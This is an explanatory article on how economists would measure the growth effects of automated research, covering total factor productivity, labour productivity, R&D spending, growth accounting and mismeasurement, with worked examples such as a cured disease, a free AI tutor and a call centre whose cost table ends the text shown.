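# Measuring how much automated research raises economic growth: total factor productivity, labour productivity and research spending

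## What is being measured when automated research is said to raise growth?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by the growth of gross domestic product (GDP), which the Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Gross Domestic Product*, defines as the value of everything the United States produces minus the value of the inputs used to produce it. GDP growth is the percentage change from one year to the next in "real" output, which is output adjusted for changes in prices.

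In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2021) writes that American GDP per person has grown by around 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, and argues that this growth ultimately comes from new ideas. Much of the deliberate search for ideas is called research and development (R&D). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' official release, *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), defines R&D as creative work done to add to the stock of knowledge, with the aim of finding new products or improving existing ones.

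Automated research is the part of research that machines do instead of people, in any field, not only AI. Research can be partly automated. In an example from *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a computer that inverts a matrix has automated one research task, but somebody still has to choose which matrix to invert.

If machines take over more research tasks, ideas may arrive faster and growth may rise. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that a technology able to automate R&D entirely, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. Checking such a claim requires knowing how long the extra growth would last and which statistic it would show up in.

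### From research to output

In Jones's account, researchers produce ideas that raise productivity, so the same people and machines can make more. Higher productivity then raises output and income per person.

Research has an unusually wide reach because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. In Jones's example, giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, but on the number of machines per person.

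The research spending share, also called R&D intensity, comes first in this chain. It is spending on R&D divided by GDP. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), put American R&D spending at an estimated $993 billion in 2024. GDP that year was about $29.3 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, so the share was about 3.4 percent. Businesses paid for most of the R&D (2.54 percent of GDP), and the federal government paid for most of the rest (0.63 percent). The share counts every dollar spent on research equally, whether or not it leads to a usable idea.

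Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much a given set of inputs can produce, which new ideas can change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of combined capital and labour input. If output grows by 3 percent and combined inputs grow by 2 percent, TFP grows by about 1 percent, the part of output growth that input growth doesn't explain. New technology is one cause of this gap, but *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the Bureau's methods handbook, also lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources between uses. TFP is therefore at best a rough proxy for new ideas.

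Labour productivity, which comes near the end of the chain, is real output per hour worked. It can rise because of new ideas, but also because of more machines per worker or a better-educated workforce.

Total output grows when labour productivity rises, and also when people work more hours. In private nonfarm business, the sector that the March 2026 release covers in most detail, output grew by 2.9 percent a year between 1987 and 2025. Hours worked grew by 0.9 percent a year and output per hour by 2.0 percent.

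The three measures cover somewhat different parts of the economy. R&D spending is a national total that includes research in government laboratories and universities. The productivity figures leave out government, nonprofit institutions and households, because statisticians estimate output in those sectors largely from workers' pay, a method that tends to show little or no productivity growth regardless of the actual change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts nonfarm business at about 76 percent of GDP in 2025, and private nonfarm business is slightly smaller because it also leaves out government enterprises. An idea from a federal laboratory can raise measured productivity only once a private business uses it.

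### Level effects and growth effects

"Raising growth" can mean a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect is a lasting rise in output. Growth speeds up while the economy moves to the higher level, then returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

Suppose output per hour would grow by 2 percent a year without automated research. In one scenario, automated research brings a batch of discoveries that leaves output per hour 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and businesses take five years to put them all to use. Growth runs at about 4 percent for those five years and then returns to 2 percent. In another scenario, automated research raises growth to 2.5 percent and keeps it there.

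| Year | No automated research | Level effect: 10 percent, over five years | Growth effect: half a point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 110 | 121 | 113 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 164 |
| 40 | 221 | 243 | 269 |

Over the first five years, the level effect is much larger than the growth effect. The two scenarios reach about the same output after 20 years, and after that the growth effect produces more output by a widening margin. A forecast of extra percentage points of growth is therefore hard to interpret unless it says how long they will last.

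Economists' models differ in the kind of effect they predict from more research. Jones (2002) explains in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* that a rise in the share of workers who do research produces a level effect in neoclassical models, the older family in which such choices do not affect long-run growth. In many endogenous growth models, the same rise makes growth permanently faster.

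The American record is evidence against the view that more research permanently raises the growth rate. Between 1950 and 1993 the share of workers who were scientists and engineers in R&D tripled, to more than 0.75 percent, and schooling also rose a great deal. Yet income per person kept growing at close to 1.8 percent a year, its average over 125 years.

Jones's explanation is that the country went through a long series of level effects. Each rise in schooling or research temporarily raised growth, and these rises came so steadily that the growth rate looked constant. By his accounting, more than 80 percent of growth between 1950 and 1993 came from such temporary sources. This interpretation depends on one model, but it implies that if research were automated one task at a time, a series of level effects could be mistaken for a growth effect for decades.

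### The growth accounting identity

TFP and labour productivity are linked by simple arithmetic. The method, growth accounting, goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. It starts by splitting the growth of output into the part that comes from more inputs and the part that does not:

Output growth = TFP growth + α × capital input growth + (1 − α) × labour input growth

Here α (alpha) is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. If that share is a third, 3 percent more capital counts for about 1 percent more output. Using income shares as weights assumes chiefly that markets are competitive and that doubling every input would double output.

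Labour input is more than a count of hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also adjusts for labour composition, meaning shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce, and gives more weight to the hours of groups that earn more. Growth in labour input is then the growth of hours plus the growth of labour composition. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides of the equation turns output growth into growth in output per hour:

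Labour productivity growth = TFP growth + α × (capital input growth − hours growth) + (1 − α) × labour composition growth

The middle term is the contribution of capital deepening, which is growth in capital input per hour worked. The ratio of capital to hours appears in official US tables as "capital intensity". The equation always holds because TFP growth is defined as whatever remains after the other terms are subtracted.

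In the March 2026 release, capital input in private nonfarm business grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2025 and hours grew by 0.9 percent, so capital per hour grew by 2.5 percent. With a capital share of a little over a third, roughly what the published figures imply, capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Labour composition grew by 0.5 percent a year and contributed 0.3 points, and TFP growth contributed 0.9 points. These contributions add up to 2.1 points, but labour productivity grew by 2.0 percent a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the difference to rounding each figure separately.

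| Period | Labour productivity growth (percent a year) | From TFP (points) | From capital deepening (points) | From labour composition (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2025 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The contribution of labour composition to labour productivity growth barely changes. The contributions of TFP and capital deepening tend to rise and fall together, and TFP's varies more. When labour productivity growth fell from 2.7 percent a year in 2000–2007 to 1.5 percent in 2007–2019, slower TFP growth accounted for 0.7 percentage points of the drop and weaker capital deepening for 0.4.

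These figures will change slightly as they are revised. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimates of labour productivity growth in nonfarm business by 0.2 percentage points for both 2024 and 2025, to 3.2 and 2.3 percent. Revisions of that size matter when judging a single year but barely change an average over 38 years.

The breakdown is useful because labour productivity can rise for different reasons. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, warns that a temporary surge of investment can raise labour productivity without any improvement in innovation, and so give a misleading signal about where the economy is heading.

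The official accounts do not cleanly assign the effects of research to TFP and those of investment to capital deepening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software and R&D as capital assets, alongside buildings and machines, so Jones's spreadsheet program would enter the accounts partly as capital. Between 1987 and 2024, R&D assets added about 0.1 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth through capital deepening.

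### One contribution, several percentages

The same contribution from research can look large or small depending on which measure of growth it is compared with. Epoch AI estimates that R&D adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth, combining an official estimate for privately financed research with an allowance for public research. That is 44 percent of TFP growth (0.9 percent a year), a fifth of labour productivity growth (2.0 percent) and about a seventh of output growth (2.9 percent).

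These fractions differ only in their denominators, so two people with the same view of research could still disagree about whether it drives half of productivity growth or a fifth.

Forecasts can also make the same gain look larger or smaller depending on the measure they use. Suppose that automation doubled the contribution of research, from 0.4 to 0.8 points a year, and that capital deepening, labour composition and hours continued as before. TFP growth would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 percent, an increase of about 44 percent. Labour productivity growth would rise from 2.0 to 2.4 percent, an increase of 20 percent that would still leave it below its 2000–2007 rate. Both figures describe the same additional output, so stating the gain as 0.4 percentage points a year avoids the confusion.

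The example holds capital deepening fixed, but firms might well invest more if research gave them better machines to buy. Some of the growth in the capital deepening column would then also be due to research, and 0.4 points would be too low a starting figure.

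## What does total factor productivity capture, and what distorts it?

TFP is the natural first measure to check for the effect of research, because new ideas let people produce more from the same inputs. But economists calculate TFP by subtraction, so it also includes everything else that changes output without changing measured inputs, as well as any errors in measuring output or inputs.

### Deriving the residual

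Suppose that real output Y depends on capital input K, labour input L and the level of technology A:

Y = A × F(K, L)

F is a production function, a rule that gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Over a short period, growth in output is approximately:

Growth of Y = growth of A + e × growth of K + f × growth of L

Here e is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent and nothing else changes, and f is the same figure for labour. Economists call these numbers output elasticities.

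Solow's method infers the elasticities from what firms pay, since nobody can observe them directly. A competitive firm keeps renting machines until the last one adds only as much to revenue as it costs. The rental price therefore equals the value of the output an extra machine produces, so capital's elasticity e equals the capital share, α. If doubling both inputs doubles output, the two elasticities add up to one, so labour's must be 1 − α. With these weights, the equation becomes the growth accounting identity given earlier, in which TFP growth, also called the Solow residual, is whatever remains.

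The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that capital input in private nonfarm business grew by 2.7 percent in 2025 and labour input by 1.1 percent. Its figure for combined inputs, 1.7 percent, implies a capital share of roughly 0.38:

0.38 × 2.7 + 0.62 × 1.1 = 1.7

Output grew by 2.6 percent and inputs by 1.7 percent, and the published figure for TFP growth is 0.8 percent. Subtracting the rounded figures gives 0.9 percent, but the Bureau subtracts before rounding. For example, output growth of 2.56 percent and input growth of 1.74 percent would round to the published figures, with a difference of 0.82 percentage points.

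TFP growth is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either one has a large effect on it. A rounding difference of 0.1 points is an eighth of TFP growth in 2025. If the Bureau had overstated output growth by 0.2 points, a quarter of that year's measured TFP growth would be an error.

Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, cites a proof that TFP growth equals the growth in what society can produce from given resources if firms are competitive, have constant returns to scale and pay the same prices for inputs. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, write that in the longer run TFP growth mainly reflects innovation in a broad sense.

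Over shorter periods, TFP growth often reflects something other than new ideas. American TFP growth fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, but the supply of new ideas is unlikely to have halved in a year. The level of TFP can also fall. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production* that it was lower in the United States in 1983 than in 1976, although the country had presumably not lost technical knowledge.

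### What else enters the residual

Moving resources between firms can raise TFP without any new idea. For example, two firms might have the same machines per worker and each employ half of the workforce. If one produces $60 of output per worker per hour and the other $40, the average is $50. If a tenth of all workers then move to the more productive firm and take their machines with them, the average rises to $52. TFP has risen by 4 percent, although neither firm has become more productive. Research may still cause such a shift, for instance if the more productive firm is expanding because of something it invented.

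Better management also raises TFP, since a well-run firm wastes less of what it buys. Byrne and colleagues describe how American manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers used information technology in the 1990s and early 2000s to reorganise their supply chains and operate with less inventory and fewer staff. New ways of organising work are ideas too, but many are never funded from a research budget. Automating ordinary work can also raise TFP, so research isn't necessarily the cause of a rise in TFP.

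Returns to scale can distort measured TFP growth because the formula assumes that 1 percent more of every input yields 1 percent more output. If it yields 1.1 percent more, the extra 0.1 percentage points are counted as TFP growth. Combined inputs grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1987 and 2025, so scale economies of that size would account for about 0.2 percentage points of the 0.9 percent annual TFP growth.

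Market power can produce the same error. In Fernald's derivation, firms charge a markup over marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Each input's elasticity is then its share of costs multiplied by the ratio of price to marginal cost, so with a markup of 10 percent, inputs contribute 10 percent more to output than the formula assumes. The markup only covers the firms' fixed costs, so they make no excess profit. Fixed costs are a source of scale economies, so the 0.2 points should not be counted once for scale economies and again for market power.

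Firms also use uncounted inputs, such as staff training, customer data and redesigned work routines. While employees build such an asset, their hours count as an input but the asset doesn't count as output, so measured TFP is too low. Later, the asset helps to produce goods but isn't counted among the inputs, so measured TFP growth is too high. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

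Estimates of how much uncounted investment distorts TFP growth vary widely. Bounfour and colleagues, in work summarised by the Centre for the Study of Living Standards (CSLS, 2026), find that standard figures may understate American TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year, with much smaller effects in Europe and Japan. Adding the full 1.6 points would nearly triple American TFP growth. Byrne and colleagues, who also added uncounted investment to the accounts, found that such corrections affect TFP less than labour productivity, because they raise the growth of inputs as well as output.

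### How hard machines and people work

A factory that adds a night shift gets more output from the same building and machines. Measured capital input doesn't rise, because statisticians assume that capital services are proportional to the capital stock. The effort people put into an hour of work also varies. In a recession, firms often keep skilled employees they will need later, even when they have little for them to do. Output then falls by more than measured inputs, so TFP falls.

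Fernald, at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, publishes a quarterly TFP series that corrects for this. He splits TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = change in utilisation + utilisation-adjusted TFP growth

Utilisation covers both the workweek of machines and the effort of workers. Neither is easy to observe, so Fernald uses hours per worker as a proxy. A firm that wants more output at the lowest cost will generally increase working hours, worker effort and machine time together. Statisticians can observe working hours, which should therefore move with the other two.

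To measure changes in utilisation, Fernald uses earlier work with Basu and others that estimated from annual data how strongly utilisation moves with hours per worker in each industry. He removes slow trends from quarterly hours per worker, keeping only fluctuations that last up to eight years, and multiplies these by the industry estimates. A weighted average across industries gives the change in utilisation, which he subtracts from TFP growth.

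The correction for utilisation can be large. According to the San Francisco Fed's August 2026 update, TFP grew by 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026, but utilisation-adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 percent. On these estimates, the whole increase came from working existing people and machines harder. The fall in the adjusted figure doesn't mean technology got worse, because the quarterly series leaves out corrections for imperfect competition and for reallocation between firms, and hours per worker is only an indirect measure of effort.

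Utilisation matters much less over several decades, since a machine can't run more than 24 hours a day. It matters most when someone treats one or two good years of TFP growth as evidence that research has sped up.

Automation could also make the proxy less reliable. If robots ran a factory through the night without staff, the workweek of capital would rise but hours per worker would not. Fernald's method would then count the extra output as better technology.

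### Different models give different TFP

Erdil and colleagues describe TFP as a latent variable, meaning that economists infer it with a model instead of measuring it directly. Two careful researchers can therefore get different TFP figures for the same country and period.

One choice is whether to separate the effect of ideas on TFP from the effect of resource allocation. Erdil and colleagues cite a model by Jones that includes a term for misallocation. If allocation improved over the period, that improvement accounts for some of the growth in TFP, and ideas account for less.

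Estimates of TFP growth also depend on how human capital, the skills people bring to work, is measured. If graduates earn more partly because employers value the credential rather than the skill, weighting their hours by pay overstates the growth of labour input and understates TFP growth. In the American accounts the error could be at most about 0.3 percentage points a year, because that is the whole contribution of labour composition.

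The capital share is also uncertain. Statisticians often calculate it as whatever income doesn't go to labour, so it includes monopoly profits. Between 1987 and 2025, capital input grew by 3.4 percent a year and labour input by 1.4 percent. If capital's true weight were 0.30 instead of 0.38, shifting the difference to labour would lower the growth of combined inputs by 0.16 percentage points a year and raise TFP growth by the same amount, or almost a fifth.

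Researchers sometimes disagree about output itself. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of Chinese TFP growth. One, based on official GDP growth, is 3.6 percent a year from 1978 to 2004, enough to multiply TFP by two and a half over the period. The other is around zero, because it uses an output series in which China was already richer in 1978 and so grew less afterwards.

American GDP figures are much less controversial, but the weights and the treatment of skills are also debatable there. Any resulting error carries over to estimates of the returns to research, which economists often make by comparing TFP growth with the growth of research effort.

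### New goods and better goods

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If a product improves and its price rises, they have to decide how much of the increase pays for the improvement. If they attribute too little to quality, they overstate inflation and understate growth in real output and TFP by the same amount.

The prices of entirely new products are especially difficult to track. Byrne and colleagues note that mobile phones and video recorders entered the American consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale. By then their prices had already fallen by around 80 percent, and the index missed most of that fall.

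When one company's product drives another's off the market, statistical agencies usually assume that the vanished product's price changed in line with those of surviving products (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018, *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*). But products vanish in part because something better has replaced them, so this assumption tends to overstate inflation.

In their example, prices rise by 4 percent for the 80 percent of products that don't change. Another 10 percent are improved versions from the same producer, and the last 10 percent are better products from a rival. Quality-adjusted prices fall by 6 percent for both of these groups, so true inflation is 2 percent. An agency that ignores the rivals' products and averages the rest gets 2.9 percent. If total spending grows by 4 percent, real growth is 2 percent, but the agency reports 1.1 percent.

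To estimate how much growth the United States misses in this way, Aghion and colleagues looked at the market share of surviving business premises, which they call plants. If new plants offer better products, customers should move to them and the share of the survivors should shrink:

Missing growth = ln(survivors' share last year ÷ survivors' share this year) ÷ (σ − 1)

σ measures how readily customers switch between products. If σ is 3 and the survivors' share falls by 1 percent, missing growth is about 0.5 percentage points. If customers switch more readily, a smaller improvement can explain the same loss of share, so less growth is missing.

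Using employment to measure market share, they estimate that official statistics missed 0.54 percentage points of growth a year between 1983 and 2013.

| Period | Measured growth (percent a year) | Missing growth (points) | Total (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1995 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 2006–2013 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| 1983–2013 | 1.87 | 0.54 | 2.41 |

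These measured rates are higher than the Bureau's headline TFP figures because Aghion and colleagues rescale TFP and add back the contribution of R&D. A similar study of France, described by the Institut Louis Bachelier, also found about half a percentage point a year of missing growth between 2004 and 2015.

The estimate depends on strong assumptions. Aghion and colleagues use new plants as a proxy for new products, and in their main estimate they count a plant only after giving it five years to grow. Without that five-year lag, missing growth falls to 0.23 points. Raising or lowering σ − 1 by a quarter gives estimates between 0.43 and 0.72 points.

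More than 60 percent of the missing half point comes from retail, hotels and restaurants, which may reflect the spread of national chains, and very little comes from manufacturing. It would therefore also be a mistake to credit the half point to research laboratories. Aghion and colleagues set missing growth in health care, education and construction to zero because the markup estimates they used gave implausible results for those sectors. The study therefore doesn't measure how much medical progress the statistics miss.

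### A cured disease

Suppose that private hospitals spend $10 billion a year treating a chronic disease, and automated research then finds a pill that cures it. The pills cost $0.1 billion a year to make, and the manufacturer sells them for $1 billion. The staff and equipment no longer needed, worth $9.9 billion a year, move to other industries and produce goods of that value.

| Output ($ billion a year) | Before the pill | After, counting the pill at its price | After, counting the cure at the old cost of treatment |
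|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the disease | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Other goods made with the same inputs | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Total | 10.0 | 10.9 | 19.9 |

Inputs are the same in all three columns, so any change in output is a change in TFP. If statisticians treat the pill and hospital care as unrelated products, they record a gain of $0.9 billion. If they treat both as ways to buy relief from the same disease, they record a 90 percent fall in the price of relief and a gain of $9.9 billion. Counting the research behind the pill as a capital asset would reduce the TFP gain in either case.

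Even the larger figure leaves out most of what patients care about, because output does not include longer life or freedom from pain. Some patients will return to work, but that does little for TFP because it raises labour input along with output. Patients who already had jobs and can now work better would raise TFP, because they produce more in the same hours.

Many hospitals are nonprofit or public, so they fall outside the official TFP figures. Because GDP values their output largely at cost, a public hospital that cured twice as many patients with the same budget might show no gain in measured output. Heys, in an article summarised by CSLS, describes ways to adjust the output of British health and education services for quality, and suggests that public services may have contributed more to productivity growth than people thought.

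### A free AI tutor

Suppose a company offers families a free AI tutor. Under the standard rules, the lessons add nothing to GDP or TFP because families don't pay for them. If families stop paying human tutors, measured output falls until those tutors find other work.

Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, propose a way to include such services. They treat free content as barter, which users receive in exchange for watching advertisements, handing over data or, in the case of free chatbots, receiving marketing for the paid version. They value the content at what it costs to provide. If the tutor cost $1 billion a year to run and households accounted for 60 percent of its use, GDP would rise by $0.6 billion. Business use would count as an input to the businesses' own production and would not directly change GDP.

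When applied to all free content, including television, web search and AI, the method adds 0.08 percentage points a year to measured productivity growth between 1995 and 2022, and 0.18 points a year between 2022 and 2025. These figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's summary of the work, *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*.

The recent figure relies on a rough price index. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the price of AI-created content fell by 41 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Half of the index behind that estimate tracks the size of AI training datasets, which doubles about every eight months, but an AI tutor trained on twice as much data doesn't necessarily teach twice as well.

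Valuing the tutor at cost also ignores how much families would pay for it. Brynjolfsson (2025) presents an alternative measure, GDP-B, which adds the benefits consumers get from new and free goods. It relies on experiments in which people choose between money and keeping a service such as Facebook, knowing that they might really lose access. If a family would demand $500 to give up a tutor that costs $10 to provide, GDP-B could include most of the $490 difference, known as consumer surplus.

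Whether TFP should include the tutor is a separate question. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, points out that GDP has never measured consumer surplus, for digital products or anything else. Byrne and colleagues argue that free digital services mostly help people use their own time at home better, and so don't show that businesses have become more productive. On that view, leaving out the tutor isn't an error, but it makes TFP a poor guide to the tutor's value.

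The tutor could still raise TFP later if its pupils learn more in the same number of years and so become better workers. If they become better workers by staying in education longer, the gain would count as higher labour input, which already accounts for years of schooling.

### Mismeasurement and the productivity slowdown

American productivity growth slowed sharply after 2004, just as smartphones and social media were spreading. Some economists suspected that the slowdown was partly an illusion created by unmeasured digital output. That could be true only if the statistics missed more growth after 2004 than they had before.

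Byrne and colleagues found little evidence that mismeasurement explains the productivity slowdown after 2004. They corrected the prices of computers, communications equipment and software, and added investment that had not been counted. The corrections raised growth after 2004, but raised it more between 1995 and 2004, when the United States made more of its own computer hardware. The slowdown in labour productivity therefore became slightly worse, and the 1¼-point slowdown in TFP growth hardly changed. Productivity growth had slowed in about two-thirds of industries, including wholesale and retail trade and much of manufacturing, where measurement is relatively good.

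Syverson calculated how much output would have to be missing from the statistics for mismeasurement to explain the slowdown in American productivity growth. If labour productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 per person. The largest estimate he found of the internet's benefits to consumers was less than a third of that. For digital industries to account for the whole gap, their true labour productivity would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years. Productivity growth also slowed in at least two dozen other advanced economies, and it didn't slow more in the countries that made or used the most digital technology.

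Estimates of missing growth from creative destruction also suggest that mismeasurement explains little of the slowdown. Measured growth was 1.7 percentage points lower in 2006–2013 than in 1996–2005, while missing growth was only 0.17 points higher. In Britain, improved measurement reduced the estimated slowdown in the decade after 2008 by only a quarter of a percentage point, according to the IMF's *It's Time to Modernize Measures of Growth* (2025).

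So the official figures probably understate growth, but by a fairly steady amount, which makes comparisons between past decades more reliable than the growth figure for any one decade. Automated research could change the size of this error if it mainly produced cures and free services. An OECD working paper, *Can potential mismeasurement of the digital economy explain the post‑crisis slowdown*, also judged past digital mismeasurement too small to explain the slowdown but warned that its effects could grow. In an early sign of such an increase, the estimated adjustment to TFP for free content is 0.1 percentage points a year larger for 2022 to 2025 than before. That increase equals about a ninth of average TFP growth since 1987.

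## Does labour productivity give research too little credit?

Epoch AI estimates that research accounts for only a fifth of labour productivity growth. The estimate treats capital deepening, which accounts for about half, as a separate source. But firms often buy machines because better technology has made them worth buying. Where research produced that technology, some of the growth that economists attribute to capital would not have happened without research.

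Suppose researchers find a better way to run warehouse robots, so that each robot moves more parcels. The warehouse's owner had already bought robots until the last one only just covered its cost. Another robot would now earn more than it costs, so the owner buys more until the return falls back to its old level. In the growth accounts, the extra output of the old robots raises TFP, while the output of the additional robots counts as capital deepening, even though both came from the same idea.

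### Deriving the multiplier

Suppose that TFP rises by 1 percent and that the capital share, α, is 0.36. Output rises by 1 percent at once. If people keep investing the same fraction of their income, the capital stock eventually grows by 1 percent too, which adds 0.36 percent to output. That extra output pays for another 0.36 percent of capital, which adds 0.13 percent to output, and so on. The additions get smaller and smaller, and the total approaches 1.56 percent:

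1 + 0.36 + 0.36² + 0.36³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 1.56

The growth accounting identity gives the same result. If the capital-output ratio (the capital stock divided by annual output) is constant, capital per hour grows at the same rate as output per hour. Leaving aside labour composition, the identity becomes:

Growth of output per hour = TFP growth + α × growth of output per hour

Solving for the growth of output per hour gives:

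Growth of output per hour = TFP growth ÷ (1 − α)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes only the standard breakdown, but its figures are enough to calculate the alternative. In private nonfarm business between 1987 and 2025, capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points a year and capital per hour grew by 2.5 percent, so α was about 0.36. Under the alternative breakdown, TFP growth of 0.9 percent accounted for about 1.4 points (0.9 ÷ 0.64) of the 2.0 percent annual growth in output per hour.

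A better-educated workforce also makes extra machines worth buying, so the contribution of labour composition rises from 0.3 to 0.5 points. Capital's contribution now includes only the effect of capital growing faster than output. The capital-output ratio rose by about 0.4 percent a year, which added 0.2 points to the growth of output per hour.

| Source of growth in output per hour, 1987–2025 | Standard method (points a year) | Crediting induced capital to its cause (points a year) |
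|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Capital | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Labour composition | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both columns add up to 2.1 rather than 2.0 because of rounding. The TFP figure in the right-hand column stays at about 1.4 to 1.5 points for any α between 0.30 and 0.38, because a lower α raises measured TFP growth but reduces the multiplier.

Applying the same multiplier raises Epoch AI's estimate for research from 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Research would then account for a little under a third of labour productivity growth instead of a fifth. Its share of TFP growth would not change, since the multiplier increases the effect of every source of TFP growth, including better management, by the same proportion.

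### Two ways to credit capital

Economists have known about this problem for decades. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, calls it misleading to judge the importance of productivity by dividing TFP growth by output growth, because the economy itself produces capital. He compares this to a sales tax, whose legal rate doesn't show who bears the cost once prices have adjusted.

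Hulten had estimated the size of the effect in a 1975 paper. TFP growth of 1.42 percent a year accounted for 34 percent of American output growth between 1948 and 1966. Including the capital that TFP growth induced raised its contribution to 2.67 percent a year, or 64 percent of output growth.

That is a multiplier of almost 1.9, which in the simple formula would require a capital share of nearly a half. According to Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity: A Short Biography*, the size of the effect also depends on factors such as how easily firms can substitute capital for labour and whether new technology mainly improves machines or workers. Hulten accepts the standard TFP figure as a measure of how much productivity has changed. The correction concerns how much of the economy's growth resulted from that change.

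The distinction matters for the debate about East Asia's rapid growth. Several studies found that the region's economies had grown mainly by adding capital and labour, which suggested that growth would fade as returns to capital diminished. In Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, conventional TFP growth accounted for about a third of output growth between 1966 and the early 1990s. When Hulten and a colleague recalculated TFP growth with the capital-output ratio held constant, the share rose to nearly half.

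*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) applies the constant-ratio method to the United States, as Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare (1997) had done for many countries. It splits growth in output per hour into changes in the capital-output ratio, changes in workers' skills, and TFP growth scaled up by 1 ÷ (1 − α). In American private business, output per hour grew by 2.5 percent a year between 1948 and 2013. TFP accounted for 2.0 percentage points of this and the capital-output ratio for only 0.1.

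### The case for the standard method

Even when research makes a machine worth buying, somebody has to give up consumption to pay for it. Jones puts the total capital stock, including housing, at about three times GDP. For capital to keep up with output growth of 1.4 percent a year, the country must devote about 4 percent of GDP to net investment. Using the multiplier counts the gains from that investment as gains from technology without subtracting the cost.

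The two methods suit different comparisons. The multiplier includes the loss of the many later investments that would not have been worth making if research had stopped in 1987. The standard TFP contribution is how much output would have risen if research had continued but nobody had saved more in response.

Investment also changes for reasons that have little to do with research. A tax break or an expected rise in demand can lead firms to buy more machines of the kind they already have. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that firms substitute capital for labour when wages rise relative to the price of capital. But growth through investment alone has limits. Baily (1990) writes that when technology advances slowly, more investment may be the main way left to raise productivity, but new investments then earn a lower return.

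Jones's full method allows for such cases, because an investment boom that outpaces output growth raises the capital-output ratio. Between 1973 and 1990, the rising ratio contributed 0.5 percentage points of the 1.6 percent annual growth in output per hour. Multiplying TFP growth by 1 ÷ (1 − α) and stopping there would miss this contribution.

Even the full method can misattribute growth when an economy is far from its steady state, the path on which capital and output grow at the same rate. Higgins (2023), in an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explains that economies approach a constant capital-output ratio only in the long run. The ratio they approach depends on how fast they grow:

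Capital-output ratio = investment rate ÷ (growth rate + depreciation rate)

If a country invests 24 percent of GDP, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and output grows by 3 percent a year, its capital-output ratio will settle at 3. If automated research raised growth to 5 percent, the ratio would eventually fall to 2.4. While the ratio was falling, capital would grow more slowly than output, and output per hour would grow by less than the multiplier implies. The reverse may have happened after 1973, in which case some of the growth that Jones attributes to the capital-output ratio was a delayed effect of slower TFP growth.

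New technology built into new machines is even harder to account for. A faster chip raises a firm's productivity only after the firm buys it, so investment affects how quickly technology improves, and technology affects how much firms invest. Hulten describes this as a two-way interaction, and neither method separates the two effects cleanly.

The multiplier is a reasonable approximation for the United States over several decades, because the country's capital-output ratio has changed slowly. It is much less reliable over a few years, because an investment boom or a recession can change the ratio substantially in that time.

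### When machines replace hours

Automation causes a separate problem for labour productivity, because it can shrink the number of hours by which economists divide output.

Suppose a call centre pays for 100,000 hours of work a year at $30 an hour and spends another $1 million a year on equipment. It then replaces 90 percent of those hours with machines that cost $2.6 million a year and handles the same number of calls.

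| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost of labour ($ million) | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Cost of capital ($ million) | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Total cost ($ million) | 4.0 | 3.9 |

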